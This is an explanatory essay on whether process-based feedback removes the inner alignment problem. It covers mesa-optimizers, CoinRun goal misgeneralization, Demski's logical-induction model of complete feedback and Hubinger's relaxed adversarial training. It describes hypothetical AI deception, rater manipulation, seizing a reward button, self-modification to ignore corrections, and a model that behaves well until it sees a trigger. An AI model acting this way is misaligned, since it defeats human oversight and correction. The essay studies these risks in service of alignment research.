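# Does process-based feedback leave a separate inner alignment problem?

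## Inner alignment and feedback on reasoning

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained AI system to pursue the objective its designers trained it on. It is usually paired with outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that expresses what the designers want. Process-based feedback is feedback on how a system reached an answer, whereas most training gives feedback only on the answer or its results. In 2020 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if such feedback were right and could reach every part of a system, no separate inner alignment problem would remain.

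### Learners, hypotheses and objectives

Training is a search in which the designers fix a measure of success and a procedure that adjusts the system toward higher scores. Nobody writes down the rules that the system ends up following. Here, a learner is the whole of any system that training changes, including whatever part decides how to respond to feedback. The training signal is the stream of scores the learner receives, such as points in a game, the size of a prediction error, or a person's verdict on a reply. The rater is whatever supplies the scores, and may be a person, a program or another learner.

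A hypothesis is one of the models or programs a learner could adopt. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis an explicit probability and shifts probability toward those that predicted the data well. A neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses, but each possible setting of its weights amounts to one, and training adjusts the weights to score better. In both cases, the data seldom single out one hypothesis, because many agree on every case the learner has seen but disagree on new ones.

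Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is an optimizer, but a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not, because its designer did all the searching. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer, its objective the base objective, and a trained model that is an optimizer a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as a counterpart to "meta"). Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the designers intend and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective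 and the mesa-optimizer's own objective.

Their illustration is evolution, which selects organisms for genetic fitness and in the human case produced brains that plan. The plans mostly aim at other things, such as food and company, and some people decide to have no children at all. The authors offer this only as an analogy and do not expect it to survive close inspection. A short formula carries more of the argument:

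θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training picks the parameters θ whose policy π_θ, meaning what the model does in each situation, scores best on the base objective, O_base. The policy is whatever scores best on the model's own objective, O_mesa. But O_mesa affects the training score only through the policy, so two models with different objectives get the same score if they behave the same way in training.

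Read strictly, this makes inner alignment a problem only about mesa-optimizers. Later writers often use the term more widely, for any mismatch between what a system pursues and what it was trained for. That wider sense is more useful here, because nobody has a precise test for "internal search". Demski complains of this vagueness in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He uses "malign hypothesis" for a hypothesis that produces catastrophic output, whether or not it contains a mesa-optimizer in any formal sense. Those that also score well are the dangerous ones for training, because nothing about their scores would lead training to discard them before the catastrophe. He argues that a rich set of hypotheses contains some malign ones, if only as a small fraction. A powerful search returns only the few hypotheses that score very well, and some malign ones score very well, so there is a chance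 that the search returns one. He doesn't estimate that chance in this argument, but says that no known result bounds it.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished systems that fail in a new setting because they lack the skills for it from systems that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal. Their test for telling the two apart takes a path through a grid of squares and compares how probable it would be under two explanations. In one, the path comes from an agent heading for some goal square. In the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. If the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the path more probable, the policy was competent and had the wrong goal. On example paths that they generated, the test gave a probability of 0.9999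 that a path to the wrong square came from an agent, and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorized route. The calculation becomes too large for anything much richer than a grid, so in their main experiments they inferred the goal from the system's behavior.

The best known of those experiments used CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed to measure how well trained agents handle new levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a single coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, giving it a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they put it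 at a random reachable spot.

The agent still ran and jumped well, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. To find out whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent went through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

The number of coins collected is a poor measure of this result, because an agent can pick up a coin by accident if it lies on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, retrained the standard agent and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy of random rightward moves. They attributed the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and their recordings include a run in which it jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found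 that their own agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treats the coin as invisible, so their agent may have been slightly drawn to it.

Two later experiments suggest that this was not specific to one game. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes, then tested each with 276 pairs of objects. Training had not settled which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should prefer, but the agents still had orderly preferences. A single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. So when training leaves a choice open, agents can still develop a consistent preference that nobody chose.

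In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the failure in a small language model. They prepared the model to mix two policies, one that answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and one that did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers on label A only. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A and fell from 0.40 to zero on label B, although the questions under the two labels were identical. The drop came because training had selected the policy that refused label B questions, not because the model had lost the ability to answer them. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but leaves open how often ordinary training does anything similar.

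None of this demonstrates a mesa-optimizer, and Langosco and colleagues say so plainly about their own experiments. An agent disposed to move right could be acting on a set of reflexes, without any search. Some researchers would classify all of this as ordinary generalization error. The CoinRun results do, however, clearly show a limit on what ratings can do.

The designers gave one unit of reward for getting the coin. On the training levels, one unit for reaching the right-hand end would have been the same reward function, so a learner that had adopted "reach the coin" would make the same moves and collect the same reward as one that had adopted "go to the end". Even a perfect rater, who knows exactly what the designers want and watches every run from start to finish, would rate the two learners identically because their runs are identical. The training procedure therefore has no way to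 tell the two hypotheses apart, and another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not change that. The reward was not at fault, since it was given only for getting the coin.

In such a case, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to arrive at some hypotheses before others. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour stand-in goals that use simpler features or bring reward more often than the real goal. In one of their mazes, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A person told to fetch the line might well have chosen the red line, and the training runs would not have shown which choice was right.

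One remedy is to vary the training levels. When just 2% of them had randomly placed coins, the agent went after the coin far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere. Such levels provide what *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls "proxy-distinguishing situations", and the paper reports that automatically selecting training environments also reduces the problem. All of these remedies require that a situation distinguishing the intended goal from the stand-in goal occur during training. Designers cannot deliberately test for a stand-in goal they have not thought of, and some situations, such as a system's first real chance to act unsupervised, are hard to stage convincingly.

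A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues suggests a different remedy. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The reward's timing shows which goal is being rewarded, because it arrives with the light and not with the press, but selecting systems by their behaviour doesn't use this information. A rater who could see what each system was computing might be able to use it to choose between them.

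### Rating how an answer was reached

Outcome feedback rates a learner's answers or actions, or their results, while process-based feedback rates how the learner reached them. If a pupil makes two mistakes that cancel out, a teacher who checks only the last line gives full marks, but a teacher who reads the working takes marks off.

People rely on process whenever results come too late or only once. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same machine to go by, but they expected it to unfold in space because they understood the plan and the parts. Another example in the post is an AI system that gives business advice. Outcome feedback would train it on returns, toward decisions that look good in hindsight, while process-based feedback would train it toward decisions that a supervisor with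 good tools and time to think endorses in advance. Many real systems mix the two. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) recommends, as a rule of thumb, outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process-based feedback where none does.

"Process" is a loose word, however, and it covers at least three things that a rater might rate.

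A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought, and a rater can grade each step. The rater has to do little more than read and judge. But the steps are themselves model outputs. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Steven Byrnes describes a system that works out of sight for five hours and then proposes to send an email. In one well-known version of process-based supervision, rating that proposal counts as process-based feedback, even though the rater saw none of the five hours of work. Byrnes describes the idea that the written steps are the only process that matters as a hope, not part of the plan.

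When feedback covers internal computation, the rater looks at what happens inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues discussed this "internals-based selection" in 2019, up to the extreme case of proving properties of a trained model, and judged it out of reach with the transparency methods of the time. The CoinRun agent shows both the promise and the difficulty on a small scale. Its network has a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses moves and is trained using the critic's estimates. When the experimenters read those estimates, they found high values at the end of the level and no discernible difference when a coin was in view. Someone inspecting the critic would have had good reason for suspicion. They would also have drawn a wrong conclusion about the agent, because the critic and the actor had learned different wrong goals. The critic put the highest value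 just short of the wall, while the actor went straight through it.

A rater could also correct how the learner changes in response to feedback. For example, the rater could give feedback on whether the learner takes an instruction literally or allows for what the speaker probably meant, or on whether it tends to attribute a reward to a place when an object was responsible. Correcting that last habit would affect how the learner behaves in CoinRun and in many other tasks. Whole-process feedback is process-based feedback that can reach every part of the learner, including the part that handles feedback.

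The idea came into AI safety from both theory and practice. In 2020, Demski asked how a machine could learn norms, such as correct usage in a language, when no rule or single judgement is ever final. He wanted a learner that could take correction on its own reasoning at every level. Ought, a research organization that worked on using language models to support reasoning, started from practical tasks such as reviewing scientific literature and making long-range forecasts. It proposed breaking such tasks into pieces that people can understand and supervising the pieces. Ought claimed only that this reduces the inner alignment risk, because a system with less hidden computation has less room to conceal information. Demski claimed that the right feedback on the whole process would eliminate inner alignment as a separate problem.

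## The argument that no separate problem remains

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), a post on how a machine could learn norms, Demski argues that a learning system should be able to take process-level feedback, meaning criticism of how it reached an answer. People can sometimes give such criticism even when they can't fault the answer itself. A system that accepts it is "essentially exposing all its innards as 'outer'", he writes, so with the appropriate feedback "there should be no separate inner alignment problem". He immediately admits that the right feedback is hard to give, because people can't expect to understand every model well enough to judge it.

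### Four premises

Demski doesn't set the argument out in steps. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. A separate inner alignment problem exists because ratings reach only a learner's outputs.
2. A learner that is open to process-based feedback exposes everything inside it to training.
3. Raters can supply the right ratings.
4. The learner applies those ratings to itself and generalizes from them to cases that nobody rated.

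If all four hold, raters mark down a wrong goal inside the learner and training removes it, just as they do with a wrong answer. CoinRun is a good test because the agent's failure there is simple and nobody disputes what it should have done.

The first premise, that the problem comes from rating only outputs, partly fits CoinRun. Outcome ratings on the original levels couldn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. But Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the fault by moving some of the coins, while still rating only outcomes. So rating only outputs causes trouble when the outputs seen in training fail to distinguish the goals. Outcome feedback would be enough if designers could stage every situation an agent would ever meet. Demski doesn't question the premise. His examples are a system that takes over its own reward signal and one that manipulates the people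 rating it, and both are much harder to stage than a moved coin.

The second premise depends on what "exposes" means. In one sense the CoinRun network was already fully exposed, since training could change any of its weights, but it was rated only on the agent's moves. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and a co-author who signs as Jérémy complained in a 2021 review that Demski defines neither "process" nor "feedback". The definitions matter because a rater who corrected only the critic in the CoinRun network would have left the actor's mistake in place.

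Demski asks for whole-process feedback, because a part that handled feedback but received none on its own work could go wrong in the same way. This demand is easy to meet in CoinRun, where a fixed program written by people turns rewards into weight changes. It is difficult to meet for a system that learns how to interpret feedback, and Demski is not sure that his own mathematical sketch of such a system meets it.

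The designers of the CoinRun experiment knew that they wanted the agent to get the coin. To rate its processing correctly, they would also have had to recognize, from the network's activity on ordinary training levels, that it was tracking the end of the level. In one respect that is easier than varying the levels, because a rater can recognize a stand-in goal on seeing it, without having to think of it beforehand as a level designer must. But the critic's misleading estimates show how hard it is to read even a network of this size.

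Demski calls it unrealistic to expect raters to do this without powerful transparency tools, which would let people see what a model is computing. If people can label only very simple examples, the learner has to work up from those to examples that people can't follow. He set this difficulty aside deliberately. When a commenter on his follow-up post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), expected transparency to be the main technical challenge, Demski answered that he was trying to design the system one would want if one had "magical transparency tools".

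The argument needs its last premise, that the learner generalizes from its ratings, because a rater can't go through the hypotheses one at a time. Suppose a Bayesian learner in CoinRun gives probability 0.2 to "get the coin", 0.4 to "go to the right-hand end", 0.3 to "keep moving right" and 0.1 to "go to the corner by the wall". If the rater rules out "go to the right-hand end", the learner divides the other three probabilities by 0.6 so that they add up to 1. "Get the coin" rises to 0.33, but the two hypotheses close to the rejected one rise as well. "Go to the corner by the wall" rises to 0.17, and "keep moving right" rises to 0.50 and is now the most probable.

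Demski makes the same complaint about Bayesian learners in general. They accept feedback on a hypothesis but learn nothing from it about similar ones, so a person would have to "find and knock out every single malign hypothesis". He wants a learner that generalizes from feedback, for example by learning that a place is a poor stand-in for an object. But then the learner decides what counts as similar, and one that already has bad goals could interpret the feedback in a way that leaves those goals unchanged. Demski therefore thinks the learner has to start out benign, so that people can trust its first simple generalizations and build on them. He offers no method for achieving this.

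### What happens to the inner problem

If Demski is right, inner alignment becomes part of outer alignment, but someone still has to find wrong goals. A school that marks only exam answers has to worry about whether the exam tests the right things and, separately, whether the pupils copied. If the school also marks how each pupil arrived at the answers, copying becomes part of what it marks, but the examiners still have to detect it.

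Whole-process feedback should give a bad rating to any learner that pursues the wrong thing. If such a learner gets good ratings, the ratings are wrong, which is a failure of outer alignment. Outer alignment could still be a very large problem, and it may even have become harder, because the ratings now have to be right about a network's computations as well as its behaviour.

If "appropriate feedback" means whatever feedback would produce an aligned system, Demski's claim is true by definition. The claim is substantive only if we can say what makes a rating right without looking at the finished system. One natural standard is that each rating correctly judges the piece of reasoning it covers. Ratings that meet this standard might not be enough to produce an aligned system, because a learner might still draw the wrong lesson from them.

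### Sufficient, necessary or helpful

One could claim that process-based feedback is sufficient for inner alignment, necessary for it, or only helpful. The 2020 sentence is a claim that it is sufficient, provided that the feedback is right and reaches everything. But that sentence isn't grounds for crediting Demski with a solution. In *Learning Normativity* he calls the idea a "preliminary step" in one possible approach, and says he isn't sure it is the right path. He also names an obstacle that good ratings wouldn't remove. A learner may have to run a malign hypothesis to evaluate it, and the hypothesis could exploit a flaw in the computer while it runs, however low a probability the learner gives it.

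Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimizers, commented under the post that he "pretty strongly" agreed that process-level feedback is necessary for inner alignment. He said his own name for it would be "mechanistic incentives". Demski had not quite said that it was necessary. He came closer in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, where he called it "obviously critical for inner alignment" and, for training in general, a good tool and "perhaps a necessary one". By 2024 he was arguing that a form of it is necessary but not sufficient. Ought claimed only that process-level feedback helps.

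The two claims have different implications if people turn out to be unable to see inside large models. The claim of sufficiency may still be true, but nobody could use it. The claim of necessity would mean that inner alignment requires something people can't provide.

Process-based feedback is also necessary only in a fairly narrow sense. A system can turn out aligned without it. The CoinRun agent that trained on varied levels learned to pursue the coin from outcome feedback alone, and a learner can also arrive at the right goal through lucky inductive bias. Demski also assumes that the designers want the system to learn inner alignment from feedback, and a design that guaranteed inner alignment in advance wouldn't need the feedback. The defensible claim is that without feedback on the process, training can't rule out some malign hypotheses, because no rating counts against them.

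### Partial and complete feedback

Demski argued for this claim in 2024 by contrasting partial with complete feedback. Under partial feedback, a learner receives information about only some propositions and fills in the rest with whatever internal structure best predicts the ones it observes. His main example is reinforcement learning, where the learner observes its rewards and sensor readings but forms its own idea of why the rewards arrive. Under complete feedback, the trainer can give feedback on anything in the system, including its hypotheses, and so can change the system however they like.

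The same rewards can fit more than one hypothesis about where they come from. Suppose a robot cleans a room while a person presses a reward button whenever the room is clean. "Reward comes from clean rooms" and "reward comes from the button" predict the same rewards as long as the person makes no mistakes. If the person presses the button in 3 rounds out of 100 when the room is dirty, the clean-room hypothesis gets those 3 rounds wrong, while the button hypothesis gets all 100 right.

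If the robot reaches for the button and the person withholds the reward as a punishment, the button hypothesis still fits, since nobody pressed the button. The person can only give a reward by pressing the button, so no series of rewards can contradict the hypothesis. A robot that plans according to it has a reason to seize the button when it gets the chance.

Manipulation works in much the same way. The hypothesis "what people want is whatever their ratings indicate" fits any possible rating, including one the learner obtained by deceiving the rater. Demski had already used both examples in 2020, after a commenter asked whether it was an established result that outcome feedback can't eliminate such behaviour. He had no result to cite and gave this reasoning instead. He added that the model that designers want the learner to have may predict rewards less accurately than the one they fear.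 A trainer with access to the hypotheses could penalise the button hypothesis directly, however well it predicts rewards.

This reasoning shows that rewards can't refute these hypotheses, but it doesn't show that a learner trained on rewards will adopt them. "Make the reward counter go up" was consistent with everything that happened to the CoinRun agent in training, but the agent learned to run to the right.

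In a comment on the 2024 argument, Steven Byrnes asked about another way to avoid the problem, which he said he had learned from Demski. An observation-utility agent judges each plan by applying its current standards to the outcome it predicts, rather than by predicting the reward signal. A cleaning robot of this kind would reject a plan to seize the button because it would foresee that the floor would stay dirty. This would protect a robot whose standards are already right, but if the robot has to learn its standards from the button, the two hypotheses compete again during that learning.

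### Hypotheses as traders in a market

Demski explains complete feedback using logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The 87,653rd digit of π either is or isn't a 7, but someone who hasn't computed it can only be more or less confident that it is. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it requires reasoners to be certain of everything that follows from what they know. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard for reasoners who need time to work out those consequences.

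Their standard uses an imaginary stock market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. Roughly, the prices meet the standard if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A trader is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.

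For example, suppose the market charged 30 cents for a share in each sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", for distant digits that no efficient program can predict. A trader who sold one share in each of 100 such sentences would take in $30 and pay out about $10, since about 10 of them would turn out true. The trader could then do the same with the next 100. Prices that meet the standard can't allow this indefinitely, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such prices settle at about 10 cents.

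Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a computer program can produce such prices, though they call the program impractical. As *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* explains, it runs a market in which every possible polynomial-time trader takes part, which makes it extremely slow. That doesn't matter for Demski's purpose, because he needs only a model in which "feedback on a hypothesis" has a definite meaning. Each trader represents a hypothesis, since its orders express a view about which sentences are true. Traders that bet well become richer and have more effect on the prices.

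Complete feedback in this model means that the trainer can insert any trader into the market. Demski himself raises the objection that traders bet on sentences, not on one another, so an inserted trader seems to have no way to mark down another hypothesis. He answers that the inserted trader can work out all of the other trader's orders and place the opposite ones.

For example, suppose a share of the sentence "the rater will approve plan P" costs 40 cents, and each extra share traders want to buy raises the price by one cent. Trader A orders 30 shares, which would raise the price to 70 cents. The trainer inserts trader B, which computes A's order and offers 30 shares for sale. The two orders cancel, so the price stays at 40 cents and A buys its shares from B.

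| | Trader A | Trader B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | buys 30 | sells 30 | 0 |
| Payment at 40 cents a share | pays $12 | receives $12 | $0 |
| Final result if the rater approves P | gains $18 | loses $18 | $0 |
| Final result if the rater rejects P | loses $12 | gains $12 | $0 |

A still wins or loses money, but its trades no longer affect the price, which is the system's probability. If A sells 10 shares in another sentence tomorrow, B buys 10, so A doesn't affect that price either.

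B can do this only until it runs out of money. If A is usually right, B loses $18 on each bet of this size, and a trader that started with $90 is bankrupt after five. Demski also mentions more direct methods that would avoid these losses. The trainer could adjust how much weight each trader has in the market, or the traders could have some way to bet on one another's weights.

### Legitimate feedback

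Demski presents complete feedback as a simple, weak form of corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction from the people responsible for it. He suggests that if the trainer can make any change by giving feedback, the system has in some sense no incentive to avoid the feedback, though he says he has yet to work out in what sense. In his example, a system predicts that its user will soon tell it that doing nothing is best, so it stops at once. If the user wants it to carry on until then, they can plan to tell it instead to stay still from then on, until told otherwise.

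However, acting on predicted feedback is risky. Suppose a system predicts that its user will approve a plan after seeing a misleading chart. If the system treats the predicted approval as evidence that the plan is good, it has a reason to show the chart.

Demski therefore distinguishes feedback that people have already given, which the system accepts, from feedback that it expects, which it may or may not trust. The trainer has to teach it which expected feedback is legitimate, and in particular that approval gained by manipulating people is not. The system also has to work to keep its feedback legitimate, which in practice means leaving out the chart.

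A system's learned idea of legitimacy can be wrong, and the error could do serious harm. The system might alter itself to ignore future corrections because it mistakenly classified them as corrupt. Demski leaves open whether a design can remove the incentive for this self-modification without bringing back the incentive to manipulate people.

Mesa-optimizers, which Demski here calls inner optimizers, can still arise under complete feedback. Suppose trader A holds shares in "the rater will approve plan P" and nobody has inserted trader B. The high price of those shares leads the system to recommend P with great confidence, that confidence sways the rater, and A collects its $1 a share. A's prediction was correct only because it helped bring about the approval, but A is now richer and has more influence over the next recommendation.

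Demski says the trainer has to give feedback against hypotheses like this one. He thinks complete feedback puts the trainer in a better position than reward alone. When reward is the only feedback, every hypothesis gains influence by getting more reward. Under complete feedback, hypotheses compete for different kinds of approval, so a trainer can favour one that opposes manipulation. But the trainer first has to notice that A is manipulating, and the ability to insert traders doesn't help with that. Demski therefore calls complete feedback necessary for safety "in some sense", but far from sufficient.

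### Beliefs, desires and edits that training undoes

Byrnes's first objection was that logical induction is about beliefs, while corrigibility is about desires. He wrote that the ability to make an AI system believe the sky is green might be useful, but would be an odd example of corrigibility. People can find a plan attractive but unlikely to happen, or the reverse, and Byrnes believes there are good reasons why the brain keeps the two judgements separate.

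Demski replied that he wasn't merging them. Logical induction can represent uncertain quantities, and a designer can use some of them to represent desires. He also wouldn't exempt a system that only predicts. Its predictions affect the world once somebody acts on them, and users can turn a good predictor into something like an agent by asking it how to achieve their aims. Also, any rich enough set of hypotheses contains some that use predictions as actions, as trader A did, and checking predictions for truth doesn't remove those hypotheses.

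Byrnes thought it misleading to call such quantities desires. He described a system that carries out whatever it predicts about its own actions. Whether it predicts that it will stand up or stay seated, it does what it predicted, so the prediction is correct either way. Accuracy therefore can't determine which of the two it does. Something else has to, and Byrnes thinks that in people this is a separate system that judges expectations as good or bad. Demski suspected that they didn't really disagree. He pointed out that a simple maze-solving program uses stored estimates of future reward to choose its turns, and that calling the estimates predictions doesn't make them less useful for choosing.

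They did disagree about whether a capable system needs a rich set of hypotheses at all. Byrnes suggested restricting the system's world model to a limited class, such as Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), and having its other parts provide the ability to act. If this works, the predictive part could not contain malign hypotheses, and Demski's argument that feedback must be able to reach them there would be much weaker. Nobody has shown that it works for a system with the abilities they had in mind.

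Byrnes's other objection, which Demski left unanswered in the thread, is more troublesome. If training continually adjusts a system to reduce some measure of error, and the trainer makes a change that increases that error, training will tend to counteract the change. For example, if the trainer gives a system false beliefs about biological weapons, every accurate observation pushes it back toward the truth. Trader B has the same weakness, since it goes bankrupt by betting against a trader that is usually right. Byrnes did not object to feedback that selects between equally accurate predictions, such as standing up and staying seated, because training on accuracy doesn't favor either one. He would call that choosing the system's preferences.

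By this test, the CoinRun fault should be fairly easy to correct. A rating that favours the coin doesn't reduce the agent's reward on the training levels, so training shouldn't undo it. The cleaning robot is harder to correct, because the button hypothesis predicts rewards better than the one the designers want, and each mistaken press of the button moves the robot back toward the button hypothesis. Training would therefore work against complete feedback in the example that makes the best case for it.

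An occasional correction would probably not last in such a case. Training would have to optimize the ratings too, with enough weight on them to outweigh the gain in accuracy. Learning theory offers little help with this so far. Demski notes in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that the standard Bayesian guarantees limit how badly a learner can predict its observations, but not how badly it can learn from feedback on its hypotheses. In 2024 he listed the missing guarantee as an open question and said he expected a modified version of the logical induction standard to provide it.

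## When one learner rates another

Since a person can't inspect every hypothesis, people could train a second learner on a limited number of human judgements and have it rate the rest. Most plans for aligning AI systems already depend on some kind of trained helper, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Demski rejected the idea in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* because the second learner has its own inner alignment problem.

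### The rater's own inner problem

The design he rejected has two levels. Level 1 produces the answers. People examine some of its hypotheses and label each one benign or malign. Level 2 learns from those labels to predict which other hypotheses are malign, and steers level 1 away from them.

In CoinRun, level 2 might learn from a few labels that tracking a place or a direction instead of an object is a bad sign in a network. It would then give low ratings to "keep moving right" and "go to the corner by the wall" along with "go to the right-hand end". A plain Bayesian learner can't generalize like this, so level 2 supplies something that Demski's argument depends on.

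But people rate only level 2's verdicts, not how it reaches them. Suppose they label 200 of level 1's hypotheses and get every label right. One version of level 2 has learned what malign hypotheses have in common. Another applies the same rule, except that it passes any hypothesis with one particular feature, which none of the 200 has. Both versions score 200 out of 200, so the labels can't distinguish them, just as the rewards in CoinRun couldn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall. If training produces the second version, malign hypotheses with that feature can accumulate in level 1.

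Demski thinks second-level hypotheses are "just as often malign" as first-level ones unless somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. His general argument for expecting some malign hypotheses applies whether the learner's job is to answer questions or to judge reasoning. One reason to expect fewer at the second level might be that a rater with a narrow job and little information about the world has less scope for harmful plans than a general-purpose system. But a malign rater can do more damage than a malign answer, because its ratings shape everything that level 1 learns.

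A third level could rate the reasoning of level 2, but then people would rate only the verdicts of level 3. However many levels the designers add, the top one receives only outcome feedback. This would not be a problem if each level were simpler than the one below it and the top one were simple enough for people to check by reading it. Demski's two-level design gives no reason to expect this, since a rater that judges complicated reasoning probably has to be complicated itself. Demski prefers to collapse the levels into one learner that accepts feedback on itself.

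### A person helped by an earlier version

Hubinger replied to Demski that the rater could be a person who consults an earlier version of the model in training. The model would learn from the ratings and also learn to imitate how the assisted person rates. Each version would then help rate its successor. The regress would go back to a person with a weak model and could stop there.

Demski accepted that a model trained to answer all sorts of questions, including how to learn human values, would have something like feedback at every level. But he was concerned that in the idealized version, where a person consults copies of themselves who consult further copies, someone who noticed a systematic flaw in the overall reasoning would have no systematic way to correct it.

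Hubinger had worked out the details a year earlier in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), building on a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The aim is to ensure that a model always behaves acceptably, which is a lower standard than behaving well. Honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable. The hope is that the standard is low enough for training to enforce it in all cases without making the model much less useful.

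In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary (a person or program) searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, so that training can penalize the misbehaviour. This fails when nobody can produce the relevant input. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody knew the primes when Hubinger wrote, but somebody may publish them one day. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw them, since checking a proposed pair takes only one multiplication. No adversary could have triggered the misbehaviour during training, because nobody could find the primes.

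Christiano therefore relaxed the adversary's task. It no longer has to produce the input and only has to describe it, for example as "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". In Hubinger's version, training then goes as follows:

1. The adversary looks for a description, α, of inputs on which the model M is likely to misbehave.
2. The rater estimates how probable it is that an input after deployment fits the description.
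3. The rater estimates how probable it is that M misbehaves on an input that fits.
4. Training penalizes M by the product of the two estimates.

In symbols, the penalty is

L(M) = P(α(x) | x ~ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy),

where x ~ deploy means that x is an input the model meets after deployment, and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. If the description is "the input is dated 2030", the rater might expect 10% of deployment inputs to fit it and put the chance of misbehaviour on those inputs at 30%. The penalty is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

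The same assisted person plays both the adversary and the rater. Hubinger calls this person Amp(M), for "amplified". In the simplest case, Amp(M) is someone who can ask M questions. Since the rater can't run M on real inputs from 2030, the second estimate has to come from examining how M works, which makes the penalty a kind of process-based feedback. The rater starts out uncertain and should stay uncertain about an opaque model, so such a model keeps a substantial penalty even if the rater finds nothing wrong with it.

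### What has to hold at every step

In this scheme, a model helps oversee itself, which Hubinger says creates two problems. The recursion problem is that if M is unacceptable, Amp(M) may be too. The oversight problem is that even an acceptable Amp(M) may fail to correct a bad model.

Hubinger gives four conditions for solving the oversight problem. First, whenever the rater puts the probability of misbehaviour below a chosen threshold, the true probability must also be below it. Second, for every model above the threshold, there must be some description that would alert the rater. Third, the adversary must be able to find that description without too much work. Fourth, training must be able to find a good model that the rater can confirm is good. Hubinger considers this last condition the most critical. The rater can penalize a bad model on doubt alone, but needs high confidence to clear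 a good one, and can get that confidence only from good transparency tools.

For the recursion problem, he suggests rating new versions with the help of an old one that people already trust. This only has to work along the path that training actually takes, not from every possible starting model. Suppose a model needs at least 1,025 updates before it could deceive a rater assisted by version 0. The rater can then check the next 1,024 versions before deception becomes possible. The rater tests the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first fault, and so on, which takes only about ten tests. If the rater finds a fault, training restarts from just before it appeared. This search is reliable only if faults persist in later versions.

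The important number is how many updates it takes before the model can hide a fault from the rater. The model may develop faults much sooner, but the scheme tolerates them as long as the rater can still see them.

One reader of the post worried that if a model would otherwise have turned out badly, training it to satisfy the acceptability judgement might produce a model that only looks acceptable, which would make the fault harder to find. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the judgement has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. He thought the danger until then was ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits accidental features of the signal, and he considered that solvable.

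Even a small risk of losing alignment at each handover from one version to the next could still add up over a long chain. If each handover preserves alignment with probability p, and the handovers fail independently, then n of them all succeed with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the chance of success is about 0.61 after 50 handovers and about half after 69. For a 90% chance of getting through 50, each handover would need to succeed with probability of about 0.998, or roughly one failure in 475.

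Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If every failure came from a single blind spot that all versions either have or lack, the chain could succeed with a probability close to 0.99. If a slightly faulty rater is more likely to pass a worse successor, the chain's probability of success is below 0.61. The calculation also treats every failure as permanent, although a later check might catch an earlier fault. In Hubinger's scheme, however, a later rater relies on a model that may have inherited the fault.

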